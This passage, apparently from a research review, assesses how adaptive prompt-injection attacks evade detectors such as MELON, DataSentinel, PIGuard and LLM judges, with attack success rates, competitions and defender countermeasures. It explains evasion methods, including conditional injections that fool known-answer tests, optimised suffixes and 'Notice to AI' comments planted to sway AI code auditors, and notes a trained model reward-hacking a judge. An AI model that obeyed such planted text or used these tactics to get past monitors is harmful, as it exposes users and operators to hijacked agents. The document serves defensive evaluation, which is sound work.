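This is a rare direct measure of what a published design gives an attacker, because only the attacker's knowledge changes while the defence, the target model and the search method stay the same. Knowing the design raised the attacker's success rate from 76% to 95%. That gain is modest relative to the 76%, but large relative to the protection MELON still provided. The same search succeeded in every scenario when the model had no defence, so MELON stopped 24% of attacks by the uninformed attacker and only 5% by the informed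 one, a reduction of about four fifths.

If each figure comes from 80 independent searches, chance would rarely produce a gap this large, but the result covers only one target model and one kind of attack. With MELON on three other models, the search succeeded between 71% and 89% of the time, though Nasr and colleagues give no separate figures for an attacker who doesn't know the design. Their MELON setup was also less effective than the original tests would suggest, perhaps because the scenarios or the implementation differed. A fixed attack from AgentDojo succeeded against it 23% of the time on Llama-3.3-70B.

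The comparison probably understates how much publication helps an attacker who gets no feedback, because even the uninformed search had access to the agent's response to each injection. Such an attacker could still read the paper and write a conditional injection on the first attempt, though nobody has measured how often that would work.

Some evidence suggests that MELON slows down human attackers who don't know its design. Nasr and colleagues ran a competition in which participants did not know that the agents might have defences. On the one pair of tasks used to test MELON, the share of submitted injections that succeeded was lower with MELON on five of six models. On Gemini 2.5 Pro with reasoning switched on, it fell from 11.1% to 0.4%. On the sixth model, it rose from 1.9% to 2.4%. Participants still produced 69 successful injections against MELON.

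### Why the secret does not work like a key

A key protects a message because forging the message requires the key. For example, a bank can require every payment order to carry a code computed from the order and a shared key. A forger who understands the method would still have to guess the key to produce a valid code, and each letter added to the key makes it 26 times harder to guess.

Known-answer detection can't require writers to know the key, because the people who write ordinary web pages and emails don't know it and their texts have to pass. A text passes if the detection model repeats the key, which the operator has already given it. The attacker therefore only has to write something that lets the model repeat the key or asks it to. Lengthening the key from seven letters to 70 wouldn't make this harder.

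To evade the detector, an attacker must write a text that lets the model repeat the key during the test but makes it carry out the attacker's task afterwards. This is possible because the instruction before the text is different in the test and in the model's real work. Liu and colleagues used one model, trained to resist injections, as both the detection model and the target. Under an optimised attack, it repeated the key for 99% of the injected texts, so the detector let them through. In 5% of those cases, the model then carried out the attacker's task.

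Hiding the wording of the test is therefore unlikely to help much. Choudhary and colleagues argue, but don't test, that an attacker can distinguish any such test from real work because its answer is predetermined, while the answer to a real task depends on the document. The uninformed search's success against MELON suggests they are right. An injection that acts only on the user's actual request will pass whether the dummy task is a summary or a translation, so the attacker doesn't need to know which it is.

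Using many dummy tasks at once runs into the same problem. Zhu and colleagues propose averaging the similarity scores from *n* second runs, each with a different dummy task, and flagging the agent's action if the average exceeds a threshold θ. If the runs are independent and attacks have an expected similarity of μ, which is greater than θ, the probability of missing an attack is at most

exp(−2*n*(μ − θ)²).

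With 100 dummy tasks, μ = 0.7 and θ = 0.5, this is e⁻⁸, or about 1 in 3,000. But the guarantee holds only if μ is above θ. A conditional injection keeps its tool call out of all the second runs, which can push μ below θ. Adding dummy tasks then helps the attacker, because by the same inequality the average becomes less likely to exceed the threshold.

To close the gap, an operator would have to make the test look like real work to the model. Known-answer detection can't do this, because the operator doesn't know the right answer to a real task in advance. MELON can't either, because its second run must omit the user's request, and an attacker can write an injection that acts only when that request is present. Operators can still vary some settings between deployments and keep them secret. This makes it harder for attackers to practise on an exact copy, but an injection that evades detection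 under most settings would still get through.

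## How often adaptive attacks succeed against detectors

Developers usually measure a detector with a static test, a fixed list of attacks written without that detector in mind. A real attacker can keep changing an injection until it works. Researchers who attack detectors this way usually succeed far more often than static tests do, but their best success rates range from 3% to 99%. Much of that variation comes from what the attacker can see, how many attempts they get and what the researchers count as a success.

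### Why static tests overstate protection

Let *q*(*a*) be the probability that attack *a* gets past the detector and makes the target model obey. A static test with *n* attacks estimates the average,

(1/*n*) Σ *q*(*a*_i).

An attacker needs only one attack that works, so they look for the attack with the highest success probability, *q*(*a*). Suppose that 98 of the 100 attacks on a list always fail and two always succeed. The static test gives an attack success rate of 2%, but an attacker who finds either of the two succeeds every time. A list may also omit the best attack.

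*Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (Shi, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes 1,799 prompts containing injections optimised against Gemini 2.0. The attacks succeeded 92% of the time on that model and 18% of the time on Gemini 2.5, which Google had trained to resist injections. The team then optimised new injections against Gemini 2.5. In a test involving calendar invitations, the best of these stole a made-up passport number in 94.6% of conversations. The two tests used different scenarios, so the figures aren't directly comparable, but Shi and colleagues say the first test alone would have led them to overestimate Gemini 2.5's robustness.

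A static test can also be too weak to measure a detector. Nasr and colleagues ran a standard attack from AgentDojo on GPT-5 Mini, and it never succeeded, with or without a detector. Even a filter that blocked nothing would have had an attack success rate of 0% in this test. An automated search for better injections succeeded against the same model, without a detector, in 75% of scenarios.

### Twelve defences and four kinds of attack

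Nasr and colleagues ran the broadest adaptive test of detectors in the same study that broke DataSentinel and MELON. They tested twelve defences, four of which are filters that classify text: Protect AI's classifier, Prompt Guard 2, PIGuard and Google's closed service Model Armor. Three add instructions or markers to the prompt, three train the target model to resist attacks, and DataSentinel and MELON rely on a secret. Ten defend against injections and two against jailbreaks.

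Nasr and colleagues used four kinds of attack:

- Gradient attacks use a model's weights to estimate which tokens to replace.
- Reinforcement learning trains an attacking language model, rewarding it for injections that come closer to the goal.
- Search has a language model rewrite the most promising earlier attempts, without changing that model's weights.
- People write injections by hand. More than 500 took part in an online competition with $20,000 in prizes.

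All four attack methods repeatedly propose injections, score them and keep the best. For each defence, the researchers chose the attacks they thought most likely to work. They used search and human attackers against the four filters, and used gradients only against one of the jailbreak defences because they consider gradient attacks on text unreliable.

The search used the same 80 AgentDojo scenarios as the attack on MELON. Each pairs a user's request with something the attacker wants the agent to do. Gemini 2.5 Pro proposed eight injections at a time after reading a selection of earlier attempts and their results. A second language model rated each outcome from 1 to 10. The program kept a pool of good attempts that differed in length and wording, to avoid narrowing the search to one idea too early. It received the detector's scores and flags, along with the target model's replies.

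The table gives results for three target models, but the last two columns cover only Gemini 2.5 Pro. "Tasks completed" is AgentDojo's measure of how useful the agent remains. The median number of queries excludes scenarios where the search failed.

| Detector | Static attack, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Search, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Search, GPT-5 Mini | Search, Llama-3.3-70B | Median queries | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
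| None | 30% | 100% | 75% | 100% | 13 | 74% |
| Prompt Guard 2 | 26% | 94% | 75% | 99% | 21 | 72% |
| Protect AI | 15% | 90% | 81% | 94% | 30 | 39% |
| Model Armor | 28% | 90% | 56% | 82% | 22 | 59% |
| PIGuard | 0% | 71% | 49% | 61% | 46 | 39% |

With Gemini 2.5 Pro as the target, the adaptive search succeeded in at least 90% of scenarios against three of the detectors and in 71% against PIGuard. The static and adaptive results differ most for PIGuard, which stopped every static attack. Prompt Guard 2 and Model Armor did little to stop even the static attack, so the static test alone showed that they were weak on this benchmark.

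A detector's effect is the difference between the attack success rate in its row and the rate without a detector, in the first row. Prompt Guard 2 did not change the rate on GPT-5 Mini, while PIGuard lowered it from 75% to 49%. The rate with Protect AI on the same model is higher than the rate without a detector, perhaps because the two cover different scenarios. Protect AI's classifier sometimes mistook the secret the attacker was after for an attack and removed it. Nasr and colleagues excluded the attacks that this made impossible.

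PIGuard's resistance to attacks came with a large drop in the agent's task completion, from 74% to 39%. Prompt Guard 2 barely interfered with the agent's work but gave it little protection. Nasr and colleagues doubt that the more resistant detectors would keep their advantage if an operator tuned them to a tolerable false-positive rate.

Many of the injections that got through presented the attacker's action as a routine part of the user's task, such as making a record that company policy required, and contained no command to ignore earlier instructions. A detector that flagged every sentence like these would also flag a lot of ordinary office correspondence.

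### How access affects the search

An attacker with access to the weights can sometimes reduce a detector's recall almost to zero. In *Adaptive Attacks Break Defenses Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Agents*, Zhan, Fang and colleagues (2025) attacked eight defences for agents built on two small open models, Vicuna-7B and Llama3-8B. They gave the attacker white-box access to the agent and the defence, including their prompts. Three of the defences were detectors: a classifier from Protect AI, a language model prompted for a yes-or-no answer on whether a text contains an attack, and a perplexity filter, which flags text to which a language model assigns low probability.

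To get past the first two, Zhan and colleagues appended a string to each injection and optimised it with greedy coordinate gradient. The search tried to make this total as small as possible:

α*L*_attack + (1 − α)*L*_detect.

*L*_attack is small when the agent is likely to carry out the attacker's instruction, *L*_detect is small when the detector is likely to label the text benign, and α sets the balance between them. Protect AI's classifier and the agents split text into tokens differently, so the program could not optimise both losses at once and instead alternated between them, one step at a time.

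Protect AI's classifier flagged 61% of the 100 original injections. With the optimised strings added, it flagged 1% of the injections aimed at the Vicuna agent and 10% of those aimed at the Llama agent. Full attacks succeeded more than half the time against every defence Zhan and colleagues tried on either agent.

Evasion explains only part of this success. The Llama agent had followed just 9% of the plain injections when it had no defence, so the added strings must also have made it more likely to follow injections. The perplexity-filter experiment separates the two effects better. Strings optimised without regard to the filter succeeded 24% of the time against the filtered Vicuna agent, and strings fitted to the filter succeeded 76% of the time. On the Llama agent, the rates were 22% and 61%. The fitted strings came from a different program, which builds readable text instead of gibberish.

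Zhan and colleagues did not measure how often the detectors flagged harmless text. They also attacked one defence at a time, and the agents used models that were small even by 2025 standards.

Shi and colleagues at Google assumed that an attacker could see the target model's output, or in some cases its probabilities, but not its weights or what the victim had said to the assistant. They used three search methods, two of which relied on probabilities, to write a calendar invitation that would make Gemini 2.0 copy the user's passport number into the event. The same text had to work in conversations that the search had never used. Without a defence, the best attack succeeded every time.

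The researchers optimised injections against the undefended model and tested them with each detector switched on. They then repeated the search with the detector in place. The table gives the success rate of the best of the three methods.

| Detector | What it reads | Prepared without the detector | Prepared against the detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity filter | Retrieved text | 99.8% | 75.0% |
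| Self-reflection by Gemini | Retrieved text and Gemini's response | 44.2% | 66.2% |
| Retrieved-data classifier | Retrieved text and Gemini's response | 68.2% | 14.8% |
| User-instruction classifier | User's request and Gemini's response | 0.4% | 3.0% |

Adapting the attack to the detector made it more effective against self-reflection but less effective against the perplexity filter and the retrieved-data classifier. The adaptive attack did at least as well as the non-adaptive one in seven of the twelve combinations of attack method and detector. Shi and colleagues suspect that some defences give the attack's search a poor signal, so it misses injections that would have worked.

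A low success rate in an adaptive test may reflect a poor search rather than a good detector. The retrieved-data classifier looks strong if judged only by the 14.8% figure, but an attacker could have used the injection that succeeded 68.2% of the time. The higher figure is a better measure of a detector's vulnerability, but it is still only a lower bound, because a better search might find a more successful attack.

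The user-instruction classifier did best by a wide margin. This language model checks whether the assistant's proposed action makes sense given the user's request. It never reads the retrieved text, so an injection can't influence it directly. Unlike the other designs compared here, it doesn't have to recognise what an injection looks like. The test suited it, though, because copying a passport number into a calendar event is plainly not part of summarising an invitation. Shi and colleagues warn that their classifiers may do worse when an attack involves several steps.

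### What people achieve

People can find injections that an automated search misses. Nasr and colleagues compared human attackers with an automated search on 29 combinations of scenario, defence and target model that both had attacked. The search succeeded in 69% of them, and at least one person succeeded in every one.

The comparison favours the human competitors because there were so many of them. Up to several hundred people tried each scenario, while the automated search ran once, and its results varied considerably from run to run. Three competitors attempted all 29 scenarios. The best of them succeeded in 75%, only slightly more than the search, and the other two did worse than the search. The collective result is therefore better evidence of what a crowd of attackers can do than of a typical attacker's skill. It still matters to operators of popular products, who may face many attackers.

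Microsoft and its partners organised a larger competition between December 2024 and April 2025. *LLMail-Inject* (Abdelnabi, Fay and colleagues, 2025) reports that 839 participants made 461,640 attempts to hijack a simulated email assistant. An attack succeeded if the assistant retrieved the attacker's email, the detector missed it, and the assistant sent the required message to the required address.

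The organisers tested three detectors: a version of Prompt Shield, Microsoft's closed text classifier; TaskTracker, a probe that compares a language model's activations before and after it reads the emails; and a language model acting as a judge. Other levels used Spotlighting, which marks untrusted text so that the target model can recognise it, or combined all the defences.

Participants knew which defence they faced and could read how it worked. After each attempt they learned which stages their email had passed, and failed attempts carried no penalty. They could not see the assistant's reply, its system prompt or the exact names of its tools.

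The table gives the share of teams that eventually succeeded on the most complex task, in which they had to make the assistant leak a figure from another email. The success rates are for attacks on GPT-4o-mini, and the numbers of attempts are averages over both target models. The organisers measured recall in a later experiment by running the detectors on 25,323 emails that had made an assistant use its email tool.

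| Detector | Teams that succeeded | Average attempts before first success | Recall on replayed attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text classifier | 60.0% | 55 | 60.4% |
| TaskTracker | 44.0% | 165 | 76.1% |
| Language-model judge | 31.8% | 535 | 99.4% |

The judge caught nearly all the replayed attacks, yet almost a third of the teams got past it. Its higher recall mostly delayed attackers. Successful teams needed, on average, about ten times as many attempts against the judge as against the text classifier, although the number varied widely between teams and the averages exclude those that never succeeded.

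Combining all the defences lowered the share of successful teams to 16.6%. In the second round, with improved defences, no team got past the full combination when GPT-4o-mini was the target. The organisers had changed several things at once, including the classifier, the judge's instructions and the system prompt, so they can't tell which change mattered. The second round was also shorter and attracted fewer attempts. Nasr and colleagues argue that stacking detectors does not solve the underlying problem, but their results table covers each detector separately, so it doesn't contradict the second-round result for combined defences.

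### What a success rate counts

Success rates in the email challenge differ widely depending on whether they count submissions or teams. In the first round, fewer than 1% of about 371,000 submissions succeeded completely. Roughly 24,400 would have succeeded if nothing had blocked them, and the detectors flagged about 21,400 of those, or 88%. However, 60% of teams beat the text classifier on the most complex task.

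The difference comes mainly from repeated attempts. If each submission had an independent 0.8% chance of success, a team would have a 51% chance of at least one success in 89 submissions, the average number that successful teams made before first beating the text classifier. Real submissions are not independent, but the calculation shows how a low success rate per submission can still mean a high success rate per attacker.

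Most submissions failed for reasons other than detection. Of those the detectors flagged, 19% made the assistant use its email tool, compared with 4% of those they didn't flag. Blunt commands seem to be more likely to work on the target model and easier to recognise. However, some of the unflagged texts may not have been serious attacks, which would exaggerate the difference.

Success rates per submission also depend on who takes part. In one pair of tasks in Nasr and colleagues' competition, the agent was tested with and without Prompt Guard 2. A larger share of submissions succeeded with the detector for five of six target models, and on Gemini 2.5 Flash the share rose from 9.3% to 23.8%. This is probably because different people attacked the two versions, or because people reused injections that had already worked on the undefended agent, since a filter is unlikely to make injections more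 effective.

The four studies differ in almost every respect that affects a rate:

| Study | What the attacker sees | What counts as one case | Attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nasr and colleagues, search | Detector's score and flag, target model's replies | One scenario, with an injection written for it | Up to 800 |
| Zhan and colleagues | All weights and prompts | One scenario, with an injection written for it | Many, on the attacker's own machine |
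| Shi and colleagues | Target model's output or probabilities | One unseen conversation, with an injection shared by all | One, after 270 to 115,260 practice queries |
| Abdelnabi and colleagues | Which stages an email passed | One team on one level | Any number, without penalty |

Google's test was the hardest for the attacker in one respect, because the attacker could not tailor the text to the victim's conversation. In the search by Nasr and colleagues, the attacker could practise on the same scenario used to score the attack. Because of this difference, an operator can't use the attack success rates of 71% against PIGuard and 66.2% against self-reflection to judge which is harder to evade.

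Feedback also affects how well these attacks work. Nasr and colleagues note that the search would be close to random guessing if the program learned only whether each attempt had succeeded, so they passed on the target model's replies and had another model rate them. Later attack programs give even more guidance. *IterInject* (2026), for example, starts from 27 strategies that researchers drew from a public competition, and gives the language model that rewrites each injection a structured diagnosis of what went wrong.

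### Are these attackers realistic?

Nasr and colleagues wanted to find out whether each defence could be broken, not how hard that would be. In keeping with Kerckhoffs's principle, they assume an attacker who knows the system. They also give the attacker ample resources, so that a test measures the defence and not the attacker's limitations. An operator might object that real attackers have limited computing power and rarely see a detector's confidence scores. Nasr and colleagues argue that a defence isn't computationally secure if a cluster of GPUs can overcome it in a day, because breaking a computationally secure system would take more computation than anyone can perform.

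The results suggest that attackers need little computing power. When the search succeeded against Gemini 2.5 Pro, it typically needed 21 to 46 queries, depending on the detector, and it seldom improved after the first 100 to 200. The competitors needed only a web browser. Shi and colleagues spent less than $10 to produce a highly successful injection against Gemini 2.0, though without a detector in place.

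The reply is less convincing about feedback. Nasr and colleagues don't report running their search on the four filters without the scores, so the scores' contribution is unknown. Their human competitors had no scores and didn't know that the agent might have a defence, but they could watch its reasoning and tool calls. An attacker who plants an instruction on a web page sees neither. Participants in the email challenge saw less than those competitors, but they still learned whether each email had passed the detector.

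The Gemini experiments suggest that an attacker without feedback from the victim might practise on invented conversations and then send only the finished injection. Against self-reflection, this succeeded 66.2% of the time. But the attacker practised on the same model and detector that the victim used, and someone who guessed either wrongly would probably do worse. The injections that Shi and colleagues prepared on Gemini 2.0 lost most of their effect on Gemini 2.5, and Zhan and colleagues found that a string usually worked best against the defence it was fitted to.

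Another reason not to treat these rates as forecasts is that most of the target models date from 2024 and 2025, and later models may be harder to hijack once an injection has passed the filter. Abdelnabi and colleagues had GPT-5.4 write 500 new injections based on techniques that had worked in their challenge. Without any refinement, 18% succeeded on GPT-5.4-mini and 2% on GPT-5.2. An adaptive attacker would probably do better by refining them.

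### Whether attackers outside laboratories adapt

There is much less evidence from actual attacks. In 2025, Microsoft issued a vulnerability notice for EchoLeak (CVE-2025-32711), a flaw in its Copilot assistant that Abdelnabi and colleagues cite as an example of an injection delivered by email. The flaw confirms that the kind of attack in their challenge could threaten a real product, but the notice doesn't show that criminals used the flaw or how often they would have succeeded.

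A case from March 2026 comes closer to adaptation in practice. Cloudflare (2026) found scripts on Workers, its service for running customers' code, that contained thousands of lines of comments headed "Notice to AI". The comments, written in several languages, were meant to persuade any AI model auditing the code that it was safe. The scripts were part of a wave of code that used Workers to run VPN and proxy tunnels. Whoever wrote the comments expected an AI auditor and so adapted to a type of defence, which requires much less knowledge than adapting to a particular detector.

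Cloudflare added such comments to 100 scripts that it knew to be malicious or abusive and had seven language models classify them. One cheaper model's detection rate fell from 90% to 67% with as few as 20 comments. With 1,000 comments, several models became more likely to flag the scripts, and another cheaper model flagged 91% of them. The attackers who had repeated their notice thousands of times may therefore have made their attack less effective, which suggests that they had not tested it carefully.

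Cloudflare stresses how much of the file the comments take up. On average, the models detected 67.3% of the scripts without comments, 53.3% when comments made up less than 1% of the file, and 99% when they made up more than a quarter. Part of this pattern may come from file size, because the same number of comments takes up a smaller share of a larger file. The models caught nearly all scripts smaller than 500 kilobytes but only 12% to 18% of those larger than 3 megabytes, with or without comments. An attacker trying to evade these models would have gained more from hiding the malicious code in a large, legitimate software library than from adding comments to persuade the auditor.

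## What defenders can do once attackers adapt

In most adaptive tests, the attacker keeps changing the injection while the detector stays the same. In practice, operators can respond by altering the text before the detector reads it, retraining the detector, making it harder to probe, or designing the application so that a missed injection does less damage. Each of these changes stops some attackers, but the rest can adapt in fairly obvious ways.

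### Giving both models the same text

Disguised characters work because a detector and its target model process the same text differently. An operator can reduce the difference by normalising the text first, which means converting it to a standard form without decorative letters, invisible characters or encoded passages. Unicode, the standard that assigns a number to every character, defines a standard form called NFKC, which turns full-width letters into plain ones. But NFKC leaves invisible zero-width spaces in place, and it doesn't change the Cyrillic letter that looks like a Latin "a", because the two are different letters. The operator has to add rules for these cases, and such rules can damage legitimate text, as when replacing every Cyrillic look-alike garbles an email in Russian.

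Normalising creates a new mismatch if the detector scores the normalised text but the target model receives the original. An attacker can then look for texts in which normalising hides something from the detector that still reaches the target model. Chester's attack on Prompt Guard 2 worked this way, because the detector deletes spaces and the target model does not. Sending the normalised text to both models removes the mismatch, but only works if the text is still usable, and a long report is hardly usable without spaces.

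The attacker's next step is to use ordinary characters. Li and colleagues measured how much this lowers the success rate of their strings, which make language-model judges approve wrong answers. They discarded every string that contained a special symbol, a marker for a speaker's turn, or a phrase announcing an answer or a verdict. Against Omni-Judge, the remaining strings succeeded 1.4% of the time, compared with 30.4% for the full collection. Against a Qwen judge with 30 billion parameters, the rate fell only from 98.3% to 94.5%. Even "Okay" followed by a comma, submitted in place of an answer, was approved between 50% and 87% of the time, depending on the dataset. In a separate test, they removed special tokens from the Qwen judge's input and standardised the spacing, but the attack still succeeded 97% of the time, compared with 96% before.

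These judges grade answers and don't screen for injections, so the percentages are weak evidence about any particular detector. They still show that normalisation can remove nearly all of one model's weakness and almost none of another's. Normalisation also can't help with injections written as harmless-looking prose. Nasr and colleagues got one such injection past Protect AI's classifier. It presented deleting a file as the company's procedure for rescheduling a meeting.

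### Retraining on attacks that got through

Operators can also collect successful evasions and train the detector on them. Unit 42 recommends this for judges, claiming that retraining on the strings its program finds can reduce the attack's success rate from about 99% to near zero. Its announcement gives no data for this and mentions no attacks on a retrained judge.

The paper by Li and colleagues, which describes the same attack, does include such a test. They fine-tuned each judge on 10,000 examples, half of them correct answers to approve and half attack strings or wrong answers to reject. On strings from the collection used in training, the attack's success rate against Omni-Judge fell from 99.1% to 0.0%, which fits Unit 42's claim. The improvement did not carry over to a separate set of 572 strings from other families of models, where the success rate was 30.4% before retraining and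 32.3% afterwards.

Li and colleagues got better results by sorting the training strings into nine kinds of trick and training Omni-Judge on a balanced mix. The success rate fell to 10.0% on the separate set and was 12.3% on 3,954 newly discovered strings. Judges built on Qwen models improved on unfamiliar strings even without the balancing.

Li and colleagues also tested retraining against something closer to an adaptive attacker. They trained another language model on mathematics problems and used a judge to assign rewards, which the model could earn either by solving the problems or by stumbling on outputs that fooled the judge. With the original Qwen judge, training collapsed into fooling the judge in five of ten runs on one dataset and three of ten on another. No runs collapsed this way with the retrained judge.

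*PIPETTE* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a study of AI agents, found a similar problem with variety. It compared RL-Hammer and PISmith, two programs that train a language model to write injections. The researchers ran both against small open models acting as agents on 560 practice tasks and kept every injection that worked. On Qwen3-4B, PISmith broke 68.75% of the tasks and produced 7,132 working injections, while RL-Hammer broke 33.39% and produced 4,282.

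They then retrained the agents, not a detector, on each collection. One method was reinforcement learning, which rewarded an agent for finishing the user's task without following the injection. The other was imitation, which trained it to repeat the actions it had taken when no injection was present. Finally, they attacked the retrained agents on 40 AgentDojo tasks, using three attack methods not used in the training. The table gives the success rate of whichever attack method did best. The last column is for a third attack program, which He and colleagues built.

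| Agent and training method | Trained on RL-Hammer's attacks | Trained on PISmith's attacks | Trained on the third program's attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, reinforcement learning | 27.5% | 47.5% | 20.0% |
| Qwen3-4B, imitation | 15.0% | 12.5% | 2.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, reinforcement learning | 25.0% | 27.5% | 10.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, imitation | 15.0% | 20.0% | 5.0% |

PISmith's larger collection gave the weaker defence in three of the four setups. This evidence is limited because one task out of 40 is 2.5 percentage points. PISmith's collection did worse by eight tasks, one task and two tasks in those three setups, and better by one task in the fourth. On Llama, the two collections were also nearly the same size, at 1,783 and 1,671 injections. According to Zorz (2026), in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection*, the researchers chose these 40 tasks because simple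 attacks had already succeeded on them against an unprotected Qwen3-4B, so the rates are probably higher than they would be on typical tasks.

A large collection of injections does not weaken a defence by itself, since the third program collected the most, 8,299 on Qwen3-4B and 2,112 on Llama, and gave the strongest defence every time. He and colleagues think the variety of its injections made the difference. Once RL-Hammer or PISmith found a trick that worked, such as claiming the user's task was already finished, it tended to reuse the trick in new words. Both programs encourage variety only in wording, and RL-Hammer could satisfy its own variety check by changing capital letters or adding irrelevant text.

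In the third program, a language model describes how each working injection redirects the agent, and the program builds a dictionary of tricks from these descriptions. Another step rates how well the dictionary explains a new injection, with a score *E* between 0 and 1. The injection then earns an extra reward of

*w* × (1 − *E*),

where *w* is 1 if it worked and 0 if it did not. An old trick in new words has an *E* close to 1 and earns almost nothing extra. He and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't checked the language model's ratings against human ones and haven't shown that a lack of variety is the only cause of the weaker defences.

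Their complete method also trains the agent to check whether each planned action serves the user's request. Automated searches with about 250 attempts per task then succeeded at most 10% of the time on the three models tested, including one on which attacks had previously succeeded in 92.5% of tasks. However, the language model that wrote these attacks had only 4 billion parameters. Tests of Meta-SecAlign, another model trained to resist injections, suggest that a stronger attacker can make a great difference. Its reported attack success rate was 2% on AgentDojo's static attacks, but Nasr and colleagues raised this to 96% with their search. He and colleagues ran their searches against a version built on Llama-3.1-8B and never succeeded more than 12.5% of the time.

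Nasr et al. draw a lesson from image classifiers, which became robust only when training generated new attacks against the current model. Training on a fixed set of attacks failed. Even the robust classifiers resisted only the kinds of attack used in training. He et al. ran a single round, with all the attacks aimed at the original agent. DataSentinel's developers did alternate between attack and defence, but their simulated attacker never wrote the plain-language injections that later defeated the detector.

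Nobody has repeated the comparison of attack collections on a prompt-injection detector. The Omni-Judge results suggest that the outcome would be similar, and that an operator with a thousand rewordings of one evasion should count them as one. If the detector is open, attackers can download the retrained version and start testing again.

### Showing less and watching for probes

Operators can make a detector harder to search by hiding its scores and giving the same refusal whatever the reason for blocking a text. They can also ban accounts that trigger too many flags. Suppose an operator bans an account after ten flags, and each of an attacker's wordings passes independently with probability *p* = 2%. An account fails only if all of its first ten attempts fail, so its chance of success is

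1 − 0.98¹⁰ ≈ 18%.

The attacker needs five or six accounts on average, and 15 for a 95% chance of success. If the operator instead bans an account after three flags, the chance of success per account falls to about 6% and the average rises to 17 accounts. That may stop someone who has to pay for each account or prove their identity, but probably not someone who can open free accounts automatically.

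Strict bans also catch ordinary users. At a false-positive rate of 1%, someone who submits 50 harmless texts a day collects ten flags in about 20 days. The operator could let flags expire after a day, but an attacker who stops at nine flags a day could then make 50 attempts, the average number needed, in less than a week. An attacker who tests wordings on a downloaded copy of the detector never triggers a flag.

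Munirathinam's prompt-shield has an optional tracker that looks for a different sign of probing, a run of texts that score just below the threshold. It counts a text as a near miss if

*t* − δ ≤ *s*(*x*) < *t*,

where the operator sets the width δ. For each source of text, the tracker keeps a moving average *m*, which it updates after every text:

*m*_new = λ*y* + (1 − λ)*m*_old.

Here *y* is 1 for a near miss and 0 otherwise, and λ is the weight of the latest text. If the average rises above a trigger level, the tracker lowers the threshold for that source until the near misses have stopped for a while. In Munirathinam's test, the threshold was 0.7 and the trigger level was 0.3. Ten texts from one source scored 0.65 and passed. The tracker then blocked an eleventh that scored 0.63, while a text with the same score from another source passed.

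This test confirms that the software works as its developer intended, but it involved no attacker. The detector also lets every near miss through, so if an injection scores 0.65 and the target model obeys it, the threshold drops too late to stop it. The tracker should be more useful against an attacker who has to get several texts past the detector before finding a wording that the target model obeys. It might also catch an attacker who approaches the threshold from the harmless side to avoid flags, as in the cautious searches by Debenedetti and colleagues.

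Such an attacker can respond by sending nine harmless texts with each probe. Unless λ is large, this keeps the moving average close to 0.1, well below the trigger, although the attack takes ten times as many queries. Spreading the probes over several accounts also works, because the tracker keeps a separate average for each source. A user who writes about security professionally, however, may produce many near misses and end up with a stricter detector than other users.

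An operator could instead store recent texts and look for clusters of near-copies, whatever their scores. This would expose an attacker who deletes one word at a time to find out which words matter. To avoid detection, the attacker would have to change several words at once, and so would learn less from each answer.

### Using different detectors in different places

An attacker who practises on a public detector relies on the target using the same one. Munirathinam assumes that attackers know prompt-shield's code, thresholds and benchmark results but not the private state that each installation builds up, such as the tracker's averages and its store of past attacks. He concludes that techniques that depend on private state are "strictly stronger" than those that depend only on the released code. Private state prevents attackers from rehearsing against an exact copy, but it doesn't always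 make a detector harder to evade. DataSentinel's key and MELON's dummy task are private and easy to change, yet attackers evaded both detectors without learning either secret.

Prompt-shield also supports decoy tools. The operator gives the agent a tool that no legitimate task needs, such as an "admin shell", and treats any attempt to use it as proof that someone has hijacked the agent. Munirathinam used 20 software tests to check that this works but has not measured how many attacks it catches. The default names are public, so a careful attacker would avoid them. The operator can solve that problem by renaming the decoys, but they still won't catch an attacker who only needs a real tool, such as one who tells the agent to send an email with its email tool.

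Operators could also rotate between several detectors, or pick one at random for each text. Suppose an injection evades only one of three detectors. If the operator picks at random, the injection passes a third of the time, so an attacker who can keep resending it gets through after three attempts on average. Running all three and blocking whatever any of them flags would stop it every time. Random choice takes less computation and raises fewer false alarms than running all three, and it makes the attacker's feedback less reliable, but it protects less well against anyone who can try repeatedly.

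Varying defences helps most when an evasion is specific to one detector. For example, the suffix that Wen and colleagues optimised against their probe hardly affected a separate text classifier. Variation probably helps much less against injections written as routine business. Nasr and colleagues noticed no measurable difference between the kinds of attack that worked on models with protective prompts and those that worked on the same models without them. If the same attacks work either way, switching between such prompts would achieve little. The studies described here don't show how much rotating detectors would slow an attacker down.

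### Combining detectors

A set of detectors that blocks whatever any member flags is really one larger detector. Its score is

*s*_all(*x*) = max over *i* of [*s*_i(*x*) − *t*_i],

where *s*_i and *t*_i are the score and threshold of each member, and it flags a text if this is 0 or more. An attacker can search against the combined score as they would against any other, but they now need a text that every member misses. If three detectors each missed 10% of injections independently, the set would miss only 0.1%. Real detectors learn from similar attacks and tend to miss the same ones, so the gain is smaller.

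False alarms also add up when detectors are combined. Three detectors that each have a false-positive rate of 1% can together flag up to 3% of harmless texts. To keep the combined rate at 1%, the operator may have to hold each detector to about a third of a percent, which lowers recall. The operator can instead require several detectors to agree, as Vigil does by default, but then the attacker doesn't have to evade them all.

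Munirathinam tested all 34 of prompt-shield's detectors together on 20 injections he had shortened so that the detector of changes in writing style would skip them. Prompt-shield blocked all 20. A trained classifier flagged every one, and with the classifier switched off, pattern rules and the synonym detector still blocked 14.

The shortened inputs still contained blatant commands to override instructions, though, and Munirathinam had done nothing to hide these from the classifier or the pattern rules. An attacker who knew about those detectors would have rewritten the commands as well. The experiment is therefore good evidence that prompt-shield's detectors fail on different texts, but it didn't test them against someone trying to evade them all.

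Munirathinam also tested less blatant commands, using 50 generated business documents, 30 of which contained paraphrased injections. With the classifier off, prompt-shield caught 22 of the 30. It caught every attempt to steal data, misuse tools or give the model a new role, but only half of the attempts to override instructions and a sixth of those to extract the system prompt. Its F1 score of 0.815 implies two false alarms among the 20 harmless documents, a rate few operators could accept.

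Nasr and colleagues optimised their attacks against the defences they were testing. They report that these attacks continued to succeed "even when multiple guardrails are combined", and conclude that stacking detectors doesn't solve the underlying problem. They give no separate success rates for combinations, so it is unclear how much harder the attacks became. The email challenge run by Abdelnabi and colleagues suggests that combining defences can make attacks considerably harder, since fewer teams beat all the defences together than beat any single detector.

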